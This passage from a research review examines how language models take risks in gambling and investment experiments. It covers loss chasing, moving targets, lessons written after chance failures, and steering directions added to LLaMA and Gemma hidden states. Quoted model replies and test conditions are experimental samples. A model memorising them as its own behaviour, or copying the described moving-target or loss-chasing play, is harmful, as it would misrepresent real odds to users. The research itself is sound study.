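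In one game, the safe option always gave 0 points. The risky option added 1 point 90% of the time and subtracted 10 points the other 10%, for an average loss of 0.1 points. People chose the risky option in 71% of rounds, while the models chose it in 74% to 90%, depending on the model and how the researchers presented the history.

A second game reversed the payoffs. The risky option lost 1 point 90% of the time and won 10 points the rest of the time, for an average gain of 0.1 points. People chose it in only 28% of rounds, and the models in 14% to 49%. Optimism could explain the choices in the first game but not these, since an optimist should like this gamble. Both groups acted as if the rare result mattered less than it did, whether it was good or bad.

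The models learned mostly by choosing whichever option had just given the better result. Across the four games in the study, this strategy matched 78% to 91% of the models' choices and 67% of people's. After losing 10 points, a model usually avoided the gamble for one round and then went back to it. This happened even when every prompt listed all the earlier results, so the model could have worked out the averages.

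This also doesn't fit easily with the confirmation bias that Schubert and colleagues reported, because these models readily switched to an option they had just passed over if it would have paid more. The two studies used different models and games, so it's hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results. Reasoning before answering may also change how models learn. *Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* reports that reasoning made models' choices more like people's, with a mix of random and deliberate exploration.

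### Beliefs that barely move

GPT-4.1 showed almost the opposite problem in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, the 2026 slot machine study in which the model took on the roles of people with different economic identities. Its stated beliefs changed only weakly with experience. The identity in the prompt had a very large effect on how long it played, and the study warns that an opening prompt may influence an agent for longer than its designer expects. The model's self-reported risk scores also failed to predict its bets in the expected direction.

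A model playing a character may be staying in character, so this isn't clear evidence that GPT-4.1 can't learn from results. But a model that starts with too high an estimate and barely updates it will stay overconfident for a long time, even if it doesn't favor good news.

The next table compares four invented players on a machine that wins 30% of the time. Each player starts by estimating the chance of a win at 50%, and the figures are averages over many games.

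| Player | Rate after wins | Rate after losses | Estimate after 10 rounds | Estimate after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns equally from both | 0.10 | 0.10 | 37% | 30% |
| Learns more from wins | 0.36 | 0.08 | 63% | 66% |
| Barely learns | 0.02 | 0.02 | 46% | 37% |
| Follows the last result | 1.00 | 1.00 | 30% | 30% |

A player who barely learns is overconfident for a while but slowly moves towards the true odds. A player who learns more from wins than from losses moves further from them. A player who follows the last result always estimates either 0% or 100%, so every estimate is wrong even though their average is right. An experimenter who asked for an estimate only once could easily confuse these players, but asking after every round would tell them apart.

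### Lessons written after bad luck

*Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* recommends giving agents an explicit way to reflect on their results. Some agents already do this by writing themselves lessons after each task and reading them before the next one. An agent that does this risks turning one unlucky result into a rule.

In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested how 11 models learn from the results of choices in 256 invented situations. Each situation had two tools for the same job. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its recorded runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. A model read a scripted account of the previous run, in which the experimenter had assigned the outcome, and wrote a lesson from it. A fresh session of the same model then saw the full record, the previous result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

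One more failure should hardly matter here. In a sample prompt, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the other in 145 of 240. Another failure would lower the better tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, still well above the other tool's 60.4%.

Yet after the better tool failed by chance, models that read the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when they read an irrelevant note instead. Models had information about the failure in both cases, so that alone wasn't enough to make them switch. When they read the lesson after a reported success, they chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time, so the lesson alone wasn't enough either.

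Lucky successes had almost no effect. After the worse tool happened to succeed, models chose it again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. Bad luck did change their decisions, so this pattern is the reverse of optimistic updating.

The instructions for writing lessons may explain part of this difference. Nakayashiki took them from ReasoningBank, a published memory system for agents that uses separate instructions for successes and failures. After a failure, the model has to consider why the run failed and how to prevent another failure, which presupposes a cause other than luck. The record also favored the better tool, so a lesson praising the worse one contradicted more of the evidence.

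Some of the switching might have been sensible. Half the records included a statement that failures were independent and one-off, and in those records the lesson's effect was 4.2 percentage points. In the other half, where a recent failure could have been a sign of a continuing fault, the effect was 18.1 points. The lesson still gave the model no new evidence about the tools, but only the 4.2-point effect measures a clear mistake about chance.

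The models also differed widely. When given the lesson from a chance failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 27.7%. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. In one lesson, Opus wrote, "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". Each model read only its own lessons, so the results don't show whether the better models wrote better lessons or were harder to mislead.

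Nakayashiki tried two changes to the instructions. One told the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand, which reduced the overall rate of bad choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. The other used the same instruction after successes and failures and let the model say that nothing needed to change. That reduced the overall rate to 3.1%, though Mistral Large 4's rate fell only from 16.9% to 15.2%. Both changes might also stop an agent from learning from failures when a tool really has broken. The experiment couldn't test this, because none of its failures were signs of a lasting fault.

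Nakayashiki registered the design in advance and published the records, but language models did most of the work, including the reviews, and no outside researcher had assessed the study. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the lesson's advice from the effect of mentioning the failure twice. Testing a note that only repeated the failure would help separate the two.

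## What happens when a model sets its own stakes and goals

Nakayashiki's models chose between two tools but couldn't decide how much to risk on either. An agent that trades or manages a budget can decide how much to risk, and it may also set its own targets. Lee and colleagues tested the effects of both freedoms with a slot machine and an investment game, in a study they published in 2025 and revised for the NeurIPS conference in 2026.

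The revised study covers six small models from 2024 and 2025. Two are open-weight, Gemma-2-9B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, and the researchers reached the other four through company servers: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini. Much stronger models have come out since. In half the slot machine games every stake was $10, and in the other half the model chose its stake each round.

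Three of the five optional instructions told the model to set itself a target balance, to maximise its reward or to look for a hidden pattern. The other two gave it the payout and the win rate. Each instruction could be present or absent, which makes 2⁵ = 32 prompts, and the two ways of betting double that to 64 conditions. Every model played each condition 50 times, for 19,200 games in total.

Lee and colleagues measured bankruptcy and also computed three scores from the share of the model's balance that it bet. In these scores, rₜ is the share bet in round t, n is the number of rounds with a bet, and m is the number of losses after which the model bet again.

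Betting aggression = (1/n) × Σ rₜ

Extreme betting = (1/n) × (number of rounds with rₜ ≥ 0.5)

Loss chasing = (1/m) × Σ max(0, (rₜ₊₁ − rₜ)/rₜ), summed over those m losses

Suppose a player bets $10 of her $100 and loses, bets $18 of her remaining $90 and loses again, then bets $36 of her remaining $72 and wins. She has bet 10%, 20% and 50% of her balance. Her betting aggression is the average of these shares, 0.27, and her extreme betting is 0.33 because one of her three bets was at least half her balance. Her share rose from 10% to 20% after the first loss, a relative increase of 1.0, and from 20% to 50% after the second, a relative increase of 1.5. Her loss chasing is the average of these two increases, 1.25.

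### Fixed stakes and chosen stakes

Every model went bankrupt more often when it chose its stakes.

| Model | Bankrupt, fixed $10 | Bankrupt, chosen stakes | Average chosen stake | Bet again after first loss, fixed → chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | $23.50 | 68% → 81% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | $10.80 | 74% → 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $44.80 | 92% → 69% |
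| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | $17.60 | 89% → 99.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $20.00 | 94% → 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 5.4% | $23.80 | 82% → 98% |

Much of this gap arises because LLaMA staked twice as much per round and played about three times as many rounds when it could choose its stakes. A player who stakes $10 every round and plans to play 28 rounds, LLaMA's average with chosen stakes, goes broke before the end about 28% of the time. At $20 a round, that rises to about 62%. The comparison is rough because LLaMA's average includes games cut short by bankruptcy, but a fixed $20 stake is enough to produce most of LLaMA's 72% bankruptcy rate.

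When Gemini chose its own stakes, it lost everything on the first bet in 320 of its 769 bankruptcies. This can only happen if it stakes the full $100, and such a bet loses 70% of the time, so Gemini probably opened with its whole balance in around 460 of 1,600 games. This also explains why it was less likely to bet again after a first loss when it could choose its stakes, since it often had no money left.

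When GPT-4.1-mini chose its own stakes, it bet an average of $10.80, almost the same as the fixed $10, but went bankrupt in 6.3% of games, compared with none at the fixed stake. A few very large bets could cause bankruptcies without raising the average much.

### The same maximum stake

The matched-cap control separates the effect of choosing a stake from the effect of a higher betting limit. Lee and colleagues ran it on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini. Each model played 50 games in each version, with all five optional instructions in the prompt. The table shows bankruptcy rates averaged across the three models.

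| Maximum stake | Must bet the maximum | May bet less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 2.7% | 10.0% | 7.3 points |
| $30 | 4.7% | 42.0% | 37.3 points |
| $50 | 33.3% | 55.3% | 22.0 points |
| $70 | 7.3% | 52.7% | 45.3 points |

The models bet less per round when they could choose the amount, so larger stakes can't explain the gap. When GPT-4o-mini could bet up to $70, it staked $21 on average and went bankrupt in 40% of games. When it had to bet $70, it never went bankrupt.

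The difference is mostly in when the models stopped. When the only bet on offer was $70, GPT-4o-mini usually declined to bet, and if it lost its first bet it never made another. When it could choose the amount, it played every game and always bet again after a first loss. A cautious person might likewise refuse to stake $70 of her $100 but try $10, then another $10, and end up playing far longer than she would have without the option of a small bet.

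Stopping also explains the odd result that models that had to bet the maximum went broke more often at $50 than at $70. After a first loss, GPT-4.1-mini bet again in 76% of games at $50 but only 37% at $70, and Gemini bet again in 96% at $50 and 57% at $70.

Lee and colleagues put most weight on Gemini's results with a $70 maximum bet, because there it played every game in both versions. When it had to bet the maximum, it staked $188 per game over 2.9 rounds and went bankrupt 20% of the time. When it could choose its bets, it staked $282 over 5.9 rounds and went bankrupt 62% of the time. Refusals to play therefore can't explain the difference. Differences in when Gemini quit still could, since it was much more likely to quit after a loss when it had to bet the maximum.

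The same figures show that the bankruptcy rate can exaggerate how much more a model loses when it has more freedom. The machine keeps an average of 10% of everything staked, so Gemini's expected loss rose by about half, from about $19 to about $28 a game, while its bankruptcy rate tripled.

Another control compared the two versions at equal total stakes. Lee and colleagues counted how many games had ended in bankruptcy by the time the model had staked $100, $200 and so on. The models with a choice went bankrupt more often in all 24 comparisons, by 4 to 14 points at the lowest threshold. These results are weaker support than they appear, because the comparisons reuse the same games at successive thresholds and the researchers picked the thresholds after the runs. A model that stopped early also counts as a survivor at every threshold, so the control doesn't remove the effect of stopping.

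The prompt matters even more for interpreting these results. When Lee and colleagues ran the matched-cap test with none of the optional instructions, the two GPT models never went bankrupt at any maximum, with or without a choice of stake. Gemini did worse with a choice at two of the four maximums and better at the other two. So the freedom to choose a stake had no consistent effect by itself, and the large gaps appeared when the prompt also told the model to set a target, maximise its reward and look for a hidden pattern. A model that acts on the hint about a pattern has a reason to keep testing the machine, and small bets let it do so while risking less money each time.

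### Choosing once and choosing every round

To find out which part of the freedom causes the damage, Lee and colleagues increased LLaMA-3.1-8B's freedom in four steps. They ran 200 games in the version where the model picked its stake once and 100 in each of the others. The last column below is 10% of the average stake times the average number of rounds.

| Who sets the stake | Bankrupt | Placed a bet | Average stake | Bet again after first loss | Rounds per game | Expected loss per game |
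|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program, at $70 | 2% | 61% | $67.80 | 18% | 1.0 | $7 |
| The model, once, up to $70 | 5% | 87% | $36.60 | 45% | 1.9 | $7 |
| The model, every round, up to $70 | 85% | 97% | $30.90 | 100% | 15.9 | $49 |
| The model, every round, up to $100 | 80% | 96% | $31.10 | 100% | 15.1 | $47 |

The model goes bankrupt much more often when it can change its stake between rounds. Raising the maximum stake to $100 did not increase bankruptcies, and letting the model choose its stake only once increased them little or not at all, since the difference between 2% and 5% could easily be due to chance.

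LLaMA's behavior counts against the idea that choosing a stake by itself makes a model overconfident. If choosing had made LLaMA surer of winning, it should have risked more when it could choose. But it never chose the $70 maximum, and the total it staked per game stayed at about $70. It bet in more games and continued more often after a loss, but its bets were about half as large. We would also expect these changes from a player who found $70 too much to bet at once.

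The evidence is indirect, though. Nobody asked LLaMA to estimate its chance of winning, so its confidence could have risen without increasing the total it staked. LLaMA also chose how much to bet, while an illusion of control in Langer's sense would come from choosing the gamble. In Klusowski and colleagues' study, participants who picked their own number bet no more than those who were given one.

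LLaMA placed no bet in 39 of the 100 games with a fixed $70 stake, so it could not go bankrupt in them. Leaving those games out barely changes the result. Two of the remaining 61 games (3%) ended in bankruptcy, compared with 85 of 97 (88%) when LLaMA could change its stake every round. However, because LLaMA mostly declined the $70 stake or left after one loss, the fixed-stake games are a poor baseline for ordinary play and provide little evidence of how it would behave over a long game with stakes set by someone else.

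Lee and colleagues conclude that bankruptcy in this test comes from betting again after a loss, not from large stakes. That fits the table but doesn't explain why LLaMA kept betting. It may have continued because it could cut its stake to fit a shrinking balance, because it was trying to win its money back, or because being asked for an amount every round suggested that it was expected to bet again. An experimenter could separate these explanations by letting the model only lower its stake in one version and only raise it in another. In a third version, the model would choose its stake once but retype the same amount each round. If bankruptcy rose there too, the repeated question would be the likely cause.

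### Loss chasing

LLaMA averaged 0.17 on the loss-chasing score in the slot machine games and Gemma 0.31, which sounds as if both chased their losses. But a constant stake can produce scores like these too. If a player stakes s out of a balance B and loses, her share rises from s/B to s/(B − s), and the loss adds

(s/(B − s) − s/B) / (s/B) = s/(B − s)

to the sum. With a steady $20 stake and a balance of $100, that is 0.25 after the first loss, and it climbs as the balance falls. Neither model's average requires deliberate chasing. Gemma also scored higher than LLaMA although LLaMA went bankrupt far more often, so the score is a poor guide to which model loses its money.

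The six models didn't all react to losing in the same way. Among the four that companies offer through their servers, some raised their bets after wins, and others kept playing at about the same rate whether they had won or lost. In the study's first version, GPT-4o-mini chased wins most clearly, raising its bets more after wins than after losses and never stopping after five wins in a row.

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, looked for a related error, escalation of commitment, in which someone puts more money into a failing project because she has already invested in it. In the classic business exercise they used, a manager invests $10 million in one of two company divisions, learns five years later how it has done, and then divides another $20 million between the two. People escalate most when they made the first investment themselves and it went badly.

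In 2,000 trials, OpenAI's o4-mini did not give a failing division more money when it had made the first investment itself. It gave $4.65 million in that case and $5.18 million when a predecessor had made the investment. This small difference may have nothing to do with ownership, because Barkett and colleagues also told the model that management was watching its performance and that its job depended on sound judgement, but only when it had made the first investment. A successful division received about $14 million either way.

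In this exercise, five bad years are evidence about a division's future. The slot machine's odds are fixed, so five losses there don't help predict the next round. A model could therefore pull money out of a failing division because it uses evidence well, and still chase losses on the slot machine.

The models did escalate under pressure. Barkett and colleagues had pairs of models discuss the investment, and the pairs escalated in 99.2% of discussions between equals and 46.2% of those in which one model made the decision and the other advised. In another test, the prompt described an executive who had championed the failing division for over twenty years, whose stock options depended on it, and who had a divorce and a child's tuition to pay for. On average, o4-mini gave that division 69% of the money. The prompt strongly suggests that decision, and stock options are a real reason to favour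 a division. The result therefore shows that o4-mini will play a character who escalates, but it is weak evidence that the model itself tends to escalate.

Some newer models became more careful after losing. In KellyBench, where Grady and colleagues had models bet through a football season, Claude Opus 4.6 cut its stakes in one run from 25% to 15% of the Kelly amount after a series of losses. In one GPT-5.4 run, the agent concluded it couldn't beat the bookmaker and placed penny bets for the rest of the season, which was as close to stopping as the rules allowed. These runs were exceptions, and six of the 25 runs lost everything, including runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5. Both poor forecasts and poor staking contributed to those losses.

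### Targets that move

In the investment game, where the model chose between a safe exit and three losing gambles, telling it to set itself a target balance raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. Telling it to maximise its reward didn't raise the rate. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because the program misread many of the GPT models' unfinished replies.

The instruction to maximise reward was more harmful at the slot machine, where it raised the share of the balance that LLaMA and Gemma bet by 5.6 percentage points, slightly more than the 5.0-point increase from the target instruction.

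The player who needed $300 had a good reason to bet big only if she would stop once she had it. Lee and colleagues found that models often changed their target instead of stopping. The four models accessed through company servers did so in 36.8% of games when told to set a target, and in 29.3% when also told to maximise their reward. For the two open-weight models, the figures were 24.6% and 30.6%. Without an instruction to set a target, the rate was close to zero, but it was between 11% and 17% under a looser count that also treated phrases such as "reach" followed by an amount as targets.

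A model may change its target without trying to avoid the exit. For example, when GPT-4o-mini was down to $70 after a loss, it aimed to get back to $100. In another game, after doubling its money to $200, it aimed for at least $500 to have "a substantial buffer". To check for the second, worrying kind of change, Lee and colleagues used a stricter count that included only changes made after the balance had reached the existing target. All four company-served models still made more of these changes with the target instruction than without it.

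A simple bound shows why this leads to ruin. Suppose a player with balance B plays until she reaches a target T or goes broke, and write P for her chance of reaching it. Her average final balance is at least P × T. Since every bet loses money on average, that can't exceed the B she started with, so

P ≤ B/T

When the odds don't favor a player, her chance of turning $100 into $200 is at most 50%, whatever staking system she uses. If she then raises the target to $400, her chance of reaching it from the original $100 is at most 25%, and with a third doubling it is at most 12.5%. A player who doubles her target every time she reaches it is certain to go broke eventually, even if she never overestimates her chance of winning a round.

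The moving targets therefore don't show overconfidence unless the model's estimate of its chances rises along with them. The prompt might also be partly responsible. If it repeats the instruction to set a target each round, a model that has reached $200 may just follow it again and choose a target suitable for someone with $200. Researchers could test this by showing the model its original target and reminding it that it had planned to stop there. Whatever the cause, a designer who wants a safe agent could have the program end the game when the model reaches the first target it names.

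### Beliefs in the written reasoning

Lee and colleagues also searched the models' replies for signs of distorted thinking. They wrote thirty expressions based on the ideas behind questionnaires for gamblers, and fixed the list before using it. The expressions cover four kinds of distortion:

- illusion of control, with phrases such as "my system", "skill" or being able to "outsmart" the machine
- the gambler's fallacy, which is the belief that a win is due after a run of losses
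- self-serving bias, or crediting wins to good judgement and blaming losses on luck
- impaired control, meaning the sense of being unable to stop or having to recover losses

All six models used such language more often when prompted to set a target. The increase ranged from 4.2 percentage points for LLaMA to 44.9 for GPT-4.1-mini. It was still 3.1 to 41.9 points after the researchers dropped four expressions that a model could have copied from the target instruction. A separate set of keywords, which covered pattern-seeking, misjudged probabilities and raised targets, showed increases of 18 to 78 points. Those results are less convincing, because a model with no target has much less reason to write about raising one.

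Longer games could account for part of the increase. Models play longer when they have a target, which gives the phrases more chances to appear. If 3% of replies contained one of the phrases by chance, at least one would appear in 26% of ten-round games and 60% of thirty-round games. Counting the share of replies, or comparing only the first reply in each game, would correct for game length.

The distorted language also doesn't track the losses very well. GPT-4.1-mini had the largest increase in such language but went bankrupt in only 6.3% of games with chosen stakes, while LLaMA had the smallest increase and went bankrupt in 72.3%. This is the opposite of what we would expect if these phrases expressed the beliefs behind the bets, though the comparison isn't decisive because models differ in how much they write.

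The examples that Lee and colleagues print show how much context a keyword match can miss. They list a GPT-4.1-mini reply under loss recovery because it mentions being "tempted to increase the bet to recover losses faster", but the rest of the sentence warns that doing so can use up the money. Under illusion of control, they list another reply in which GPT-4.1-mini observes that its $5 bets had produced some wins and some losses, with a net gain of about $10 over the last few rounds. That observation summarizes the record and makes no claim about control.

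A reply by Claude 3.5 Haiku is much better evidence. It noted that two $5 bets had won and two $10 bets had lost, and inferred that smaller bets might help. Claude seems to have treated a coincidence as evidence that bet size affected its chance of winning. Given two wins in those four rounds, the chance that both would fall on the $5 bets was one in six, so the coincidence wasn't rare.

Some phrases grouped under the same distortion suggest opposite bets. The list for the gambler's fallacy includes both a win being "due" and a "cold" streak. A player who thinks a win is due expects better odds next time and might bet more, while one who thinks the machine has gone cold expects worse odds and might bet less or leave. In two of the printed examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote after three or four losses that it might be in a cold streak, which is a mistake about chance but not overconfidence.

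A phrase is good evidence of an illusion of control if it implies that the player's actions change the odds, as Claude's remark about small bets did. To explain the risk-taking, the phrase should also give a reason for the bet. Claude's remark was the clearest illusion of control in the printed examples, but it favoured smaller bets. It was therefore a reason to take less risk per round, though it may also have been a reason to keep playing.

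An agent's bets don't always follow its reasoning, even when the reasoning is sound. In KellyBench, nearly every model discussed the Kelly formula, but in nine of the 25 runs the agent used no principled method when betting. In seven, it wrote code for the formula but never ran it when placing bets. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct version, repeatedly failed to format its commands, and ended one season by accidentally staking 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton. Grady and colleagues traced that bet to the formatting problem, though anyone who saw only the bet might have inferred enormous confidence.

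Asking the model to estimate its chance of winning just before it bets would help show whether "my system" expresses a belief or is only a manner of speaking. Lee and colleagues didn't ask for this estimate, but they found signals inside LLaMA and Gemma that predicted the models' risk-taking.

### Telling the model that stopping is best

Since the models took so much risk when the prompt encouraged it, a prompt might also restrain them. Lee and colleagues tested this by telling the models that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once gives the highest expected value. They used a maximum bet of $70 and ran 100 games for each version. The figures are bankruptcy rates when the model had to bet the maximum and when it could choose its bet.

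| Model | Without the instruction, fixed → chosen | With the instruction, fixed → chosen |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6% → 82% | 7% → 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12% → 32% | 0% → 2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1% → 15% | 1% → 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

The average gap between fixed and chosen stakes shrank from 22.0 points to 8.2. The two GPT models contributed nothing to the change because they never went bankrupt in this test.

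The instruction almost eliminated bankruptcy for Gemini and Gemma. Perhaps they hadn't realized until then that the game was a losing one. But the instruction also came close to telling them what to do, so they may have obeyed it without revising any estimate. Testing a prompt that gave only the average loss of ten cents per dollar, without mentioning stopping, would show whether that information is enough to have the same effect.

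LLaMA still went broke in 47% of the games in which it chose its stakes. It had been given the correct odds and the best course of action, so missing information can't explain those losses. The model may have ignored the instruction, or understood it and bet anyway.

Examples had less effect than instructions. Lee and colleagues added a sample game to the prompt, in which a player either bet cautiously or kept raising her stakes. Only one of six comparisons across GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini showed a clear difference. When Gemini chose its own stakes, it went bankrupt in 21% of games after the cautious example and 52% after the escalating one. LLaMA and Gemma behaved almost identically after either example. Both sample games also mistakenly added an extra stake to the player's balance after a win. The escalating player won with a larger stake, so the error made her strategy look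 more profitable than it was. This may partly explain Gemini's higher bankruptcy rate after that example.

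## Whether a model's estimate of risk drives its bet

When LLaMA could choose how much to bet, it went broke in almost half its games, even with a prompt stating that stopping was best. A mistaken estimate of its chances could explain this, but so could other causes, and its written reasoning doesn't reliably show which is right. Because LLaMA is open-weight, researchers can also examine the calculations that turn the prompt into a bet.

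A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers called its hidden state. Later layers do further arithmetic on these numbers, and the last layer produces the probabilities for the next token. A run of losses in the prompt can affect the bet only by changing the hidden states.

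A readout is a formula that predicts something from a hidden state. Researchers record the hidden states just before thousands of bets and find the weights that best predict the size of each bet. If a hidden state had only two numbers, the formula might be

predicted share of balance bet = 0.10 + 0.05 × first number − 0.02 × second number

An accurate readout shows that the hidden state contains information about the bet. The model may not use that information when it bets, so changing it might not change the bet.

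To test for a cause, researchers change the hidden state while the model is deciding and see whether the bet changes. They add a fixed list of numbers, called a direction:

h ← h + dσu

Here h is the hidden state, u is the direction scaled to length 1, σ is the size of one step and d is the number of steps, or dose. In the gambling study, one step was 3% of the typical length of a hidden state at that layer. Any large enough push might change a bet, so researchers also need to test pushes of the same size in random directions.

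### Predicting the bet

Lee and colleagues looked for signs of the coming bet in the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B and LLaMA-3.1-8B. They first took the share of its money that the model bet and subtracted the part that the balance and round number could predict. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero at any moment. They fit their readout using the 200 features most closely related to the bet and tested it on other games.

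The table gives the readout's R² at layer 22. An R² of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect prediction.

| Task | Gemma-2-9B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Slot machine | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Investment game | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Four-zone wheel | 0.07 | 0.07 |

These predictions are weak. The typical error is only about 9% smaller than it would be from always guessing the average when R² is 0.17, and about 14% smaller when R² is 0.27.

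Some of this information is also available without looking inside the model. For Gemma's slot machine, the record of the game predicted the bet with an R² of 0.14, the features with 0.17, and the two together with 0.20. When the researchers used a fuller record of 65 items, adding the features raised R² by 0.044 on new games, but by only 0.002 when the test rounds were grouped by game situation instead. Adding the unprocessed hidden state raised it by 0.059 in both tests.

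The readout also differs from task to task, especially in LLaMA. Of the 200 features that best predicted LLaMA's bets in one task, only 11 to 28 were also among the best 200 in another. For Gemma, the overlap was 112 to 135. Features that predicted loss chasing at the slot machine did worse than a random baseline on the wheel. A readout fitted to one gamble therefore can't be used as a general measure of how much risk a model is about to take.

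### Changing the bet

Lee and colleagues turned the slot machine readout into a direction and added it to the hidden states. They built a second direction from the model's bets. They averaged the hidden states over rounds in which the model bet unusually high for its balance and the round number, did the same for rounds in which it bet unusually low, and subtracted one average from the other. A third direction tracked the model's remaining balance.

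They added each direction at six neighbouring layers and, in a separate test, removed it from the hidden states. The figures below are changes, in percentage points, in the average share of its balance that the model bet.

| Direction | Gemma, per step added | Gemma, direction removed | LLaMA, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From high and low bets | +4.6 | −3.7 | −5.2 |
| From the readout | +0.8 | −0.3 | −1.9 |
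| Tracking the balance | +0.7 | +4.6 | −0.6 |

Only the direction built from high and low bets raised bets when added and lowered them when removed. In Gemma, adding it raised bets well beyond the range of 20 random directions, and removing it cut the average bet from 6.6% of the balance to 2.8%. In LLaMA, adding it also raised bets more than random directions did, although the comparison used only five, and removing it cut the average bet from 21.1% to 15.9%. The readout direction had no clear effect on either model.

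Removing the balance direction made Gemma bet more, so its representation of its remaining money seems to reduce its bets. LLaMA showed no such effect.

Whether a readout direction appears to drive the bet depends partly on how researchers fit it. The earlier direction's failure to change the bets seems to come from the sparse features, so it doesn't establish that a model's hidden state can reveal its bet without driving it. When Lee and colleagues fitted the same readout to the unprocessed hidden states, the resulting direction did change the bets. The average share rose from 3.4% at a dose of −2 to 20.6% at a dose of +3, although they tested no random directions for comparison.

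The successful direction is also hard to interpret because it came from the bets themselves. It could represent a higher estimate of the chance of winning, a preference for risk, or just a tendency to name larger numbers. The investment game gives some support to the last possibility. The slot machine direction made Gemma choose the risky options less often in that game, whereas a general preference for risk would make it choose them more often. In Gemma's menu, the riskiest gamble was option 1 and the safe exit was option 4, so a push towards larger numbers would favour the safer options.

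Lee and colleagues had predicted this reversal from the angle between their directions, but it has other possible explanations. Gemma might bet less when it picks a riskier gamble, as a careful player would. Reversing the menu's numbering would help separate these explanations.

The direction's effects carried over only partly to other tasks. Before running the cross-task tests on Gemma, Lee and colleagues set a pass mark of eight correct predictions out of ten, but only seven were correct. All three misses were on the wheel, where Gemma already spun 82% of the time and had little room to spin more.

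The instruction to set a target also made Gemma more sensitive to the push. Each step added 4.7 percentage points to its average bet with the instruction and 3.6 without it. The instruction to maximise reward made Gemma less sensitive, with each step adding 2.2 points. The pattern didn't hold in LLaMA.

### Why the claim became narrower

The 2025 version of the gambling study made a stronger claim, that particular features inside LLaMA directly control its risk-taking. Lee and colleagues compared the model's last decision in 211 games that ended in bankruptcy with its last decision in 6,189 games that it chose to leave, and found 3,365 features that differed between the two groups. They then replaced feature values with the averages from one group or the other, and reported that 441 features changed what the model did. The 361 "safe" features raised the rate of stopping by 28% to 30%, and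 the 80 "risky" ones raised the bankruptcy rate by about 12% in risky situations.

In this comparison, the last decision before a bankruptcy is always a bet, often with little money left, while the last decision in the other games is always to stop. The features could therefore differ because of the balance or the action, without representing risk. Lee and colleagues also ran only 30 trials per condition, so a stopping rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. If they used the same trials to select the features and to measure the features' effects, the reported effects are probably too large.

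The revised study compared large and small bets round by round, adjusted for the balance and round number, and tested the directions on games not used to build them. It also added Gemma and compared the directions with random ones. One direction had seemed to separate bankruptcy from stopping across tasks, but with the balance removed from Gemma's hidden states, Gemma's direction did worse than random ones. LLaMA's still did better than random, though only slightly in the investment game.

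These results support the narrower claim that a direction built from a model's bets can change its bets. They don't directly refute the earlier result, because the first version replaced individual features in layers 25 to 31, while the revised study added whole directions in earlier layers. LLaMA also played very differently, going bankrupt in about 3% of slot machine games in the first version and 36% in the revised one.

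### What a model says about risk and what it does

Researchers can also test whether a model's self-description and behaviour have a common cause by adding directions to its internal activations. Kocielnik and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B, adding the same directions while each model answered two questionnaires and while it played the card and balloon tasks. One questionnaire measured broad personality traits, and the other asked directly about willingness to take risks.

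Directions built from descriptions of people changed only how the models described themselves, while directions built from the models' own choices mainly changed how they played. Kocielnik and colleagues counted an effect as clear if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random directions. For the directions built from the models' choices, the median effect on self-description was only 1.8 standard deviations.

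Directions built from contrasting task instructions, such as to turn over as many cards as possible or to avoid risk, seemed to affect both behaviour and self-description. They clearly changed behaviour in 11 of 16 comparisons and self-description in 24 of 32. A shared attitude to risk would produce this pattern, but so would a direction that made the models favour larger numbers.

To check, the researchers built twelve directions for surface cues such as large quantities, the wording of the task and the format of the answer, and subtracted these from the original directions. This left only 32% of the instructions' effect on behaviour but about two thirds of their effect on self-description. Quantity cues accounted for most of the lost effect on behaviour. The own-choice directions kept 74% of their effect on behaviour. The same check on Lee and colleagues' successful direction would show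 how much of its effect comes from a preference for larger numbers.

Kocielnik and colleagues then added two directions at once, one that changed behaviour and one that changed self-description. When both pointed towards more risk or both towards less, the model's play and self-description moved together in 91% of cases. When the researchers reversed the self-description direction, play and self-description moved in opposite ways in 77% of cases, so a model could describe itself as more cautious while turning over more cards. This shows that self-description and behaviour can diverge under deliberate interference, but it doesn't show that they diverge in ordinary play.

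Neither questionnaire asked the models to estimate a probability, and those estimates matter more for explaining overconfidence than attitudes to risk do. The results are a reason not to trust a model's account of its attitude to risk, but we can't tell from them whether its estimate of the odds affects its bets. The researchers also measured single decisions, so the models had no wins or losses to react to.

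### Information that doesn't reach the action

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* measured a model's beliefs about facts rather than odds. The model, gpt-oss-20b, moved through a grid with walls, a key and a locked door. It could see the whole grid before each move, so it had all the information it needed.

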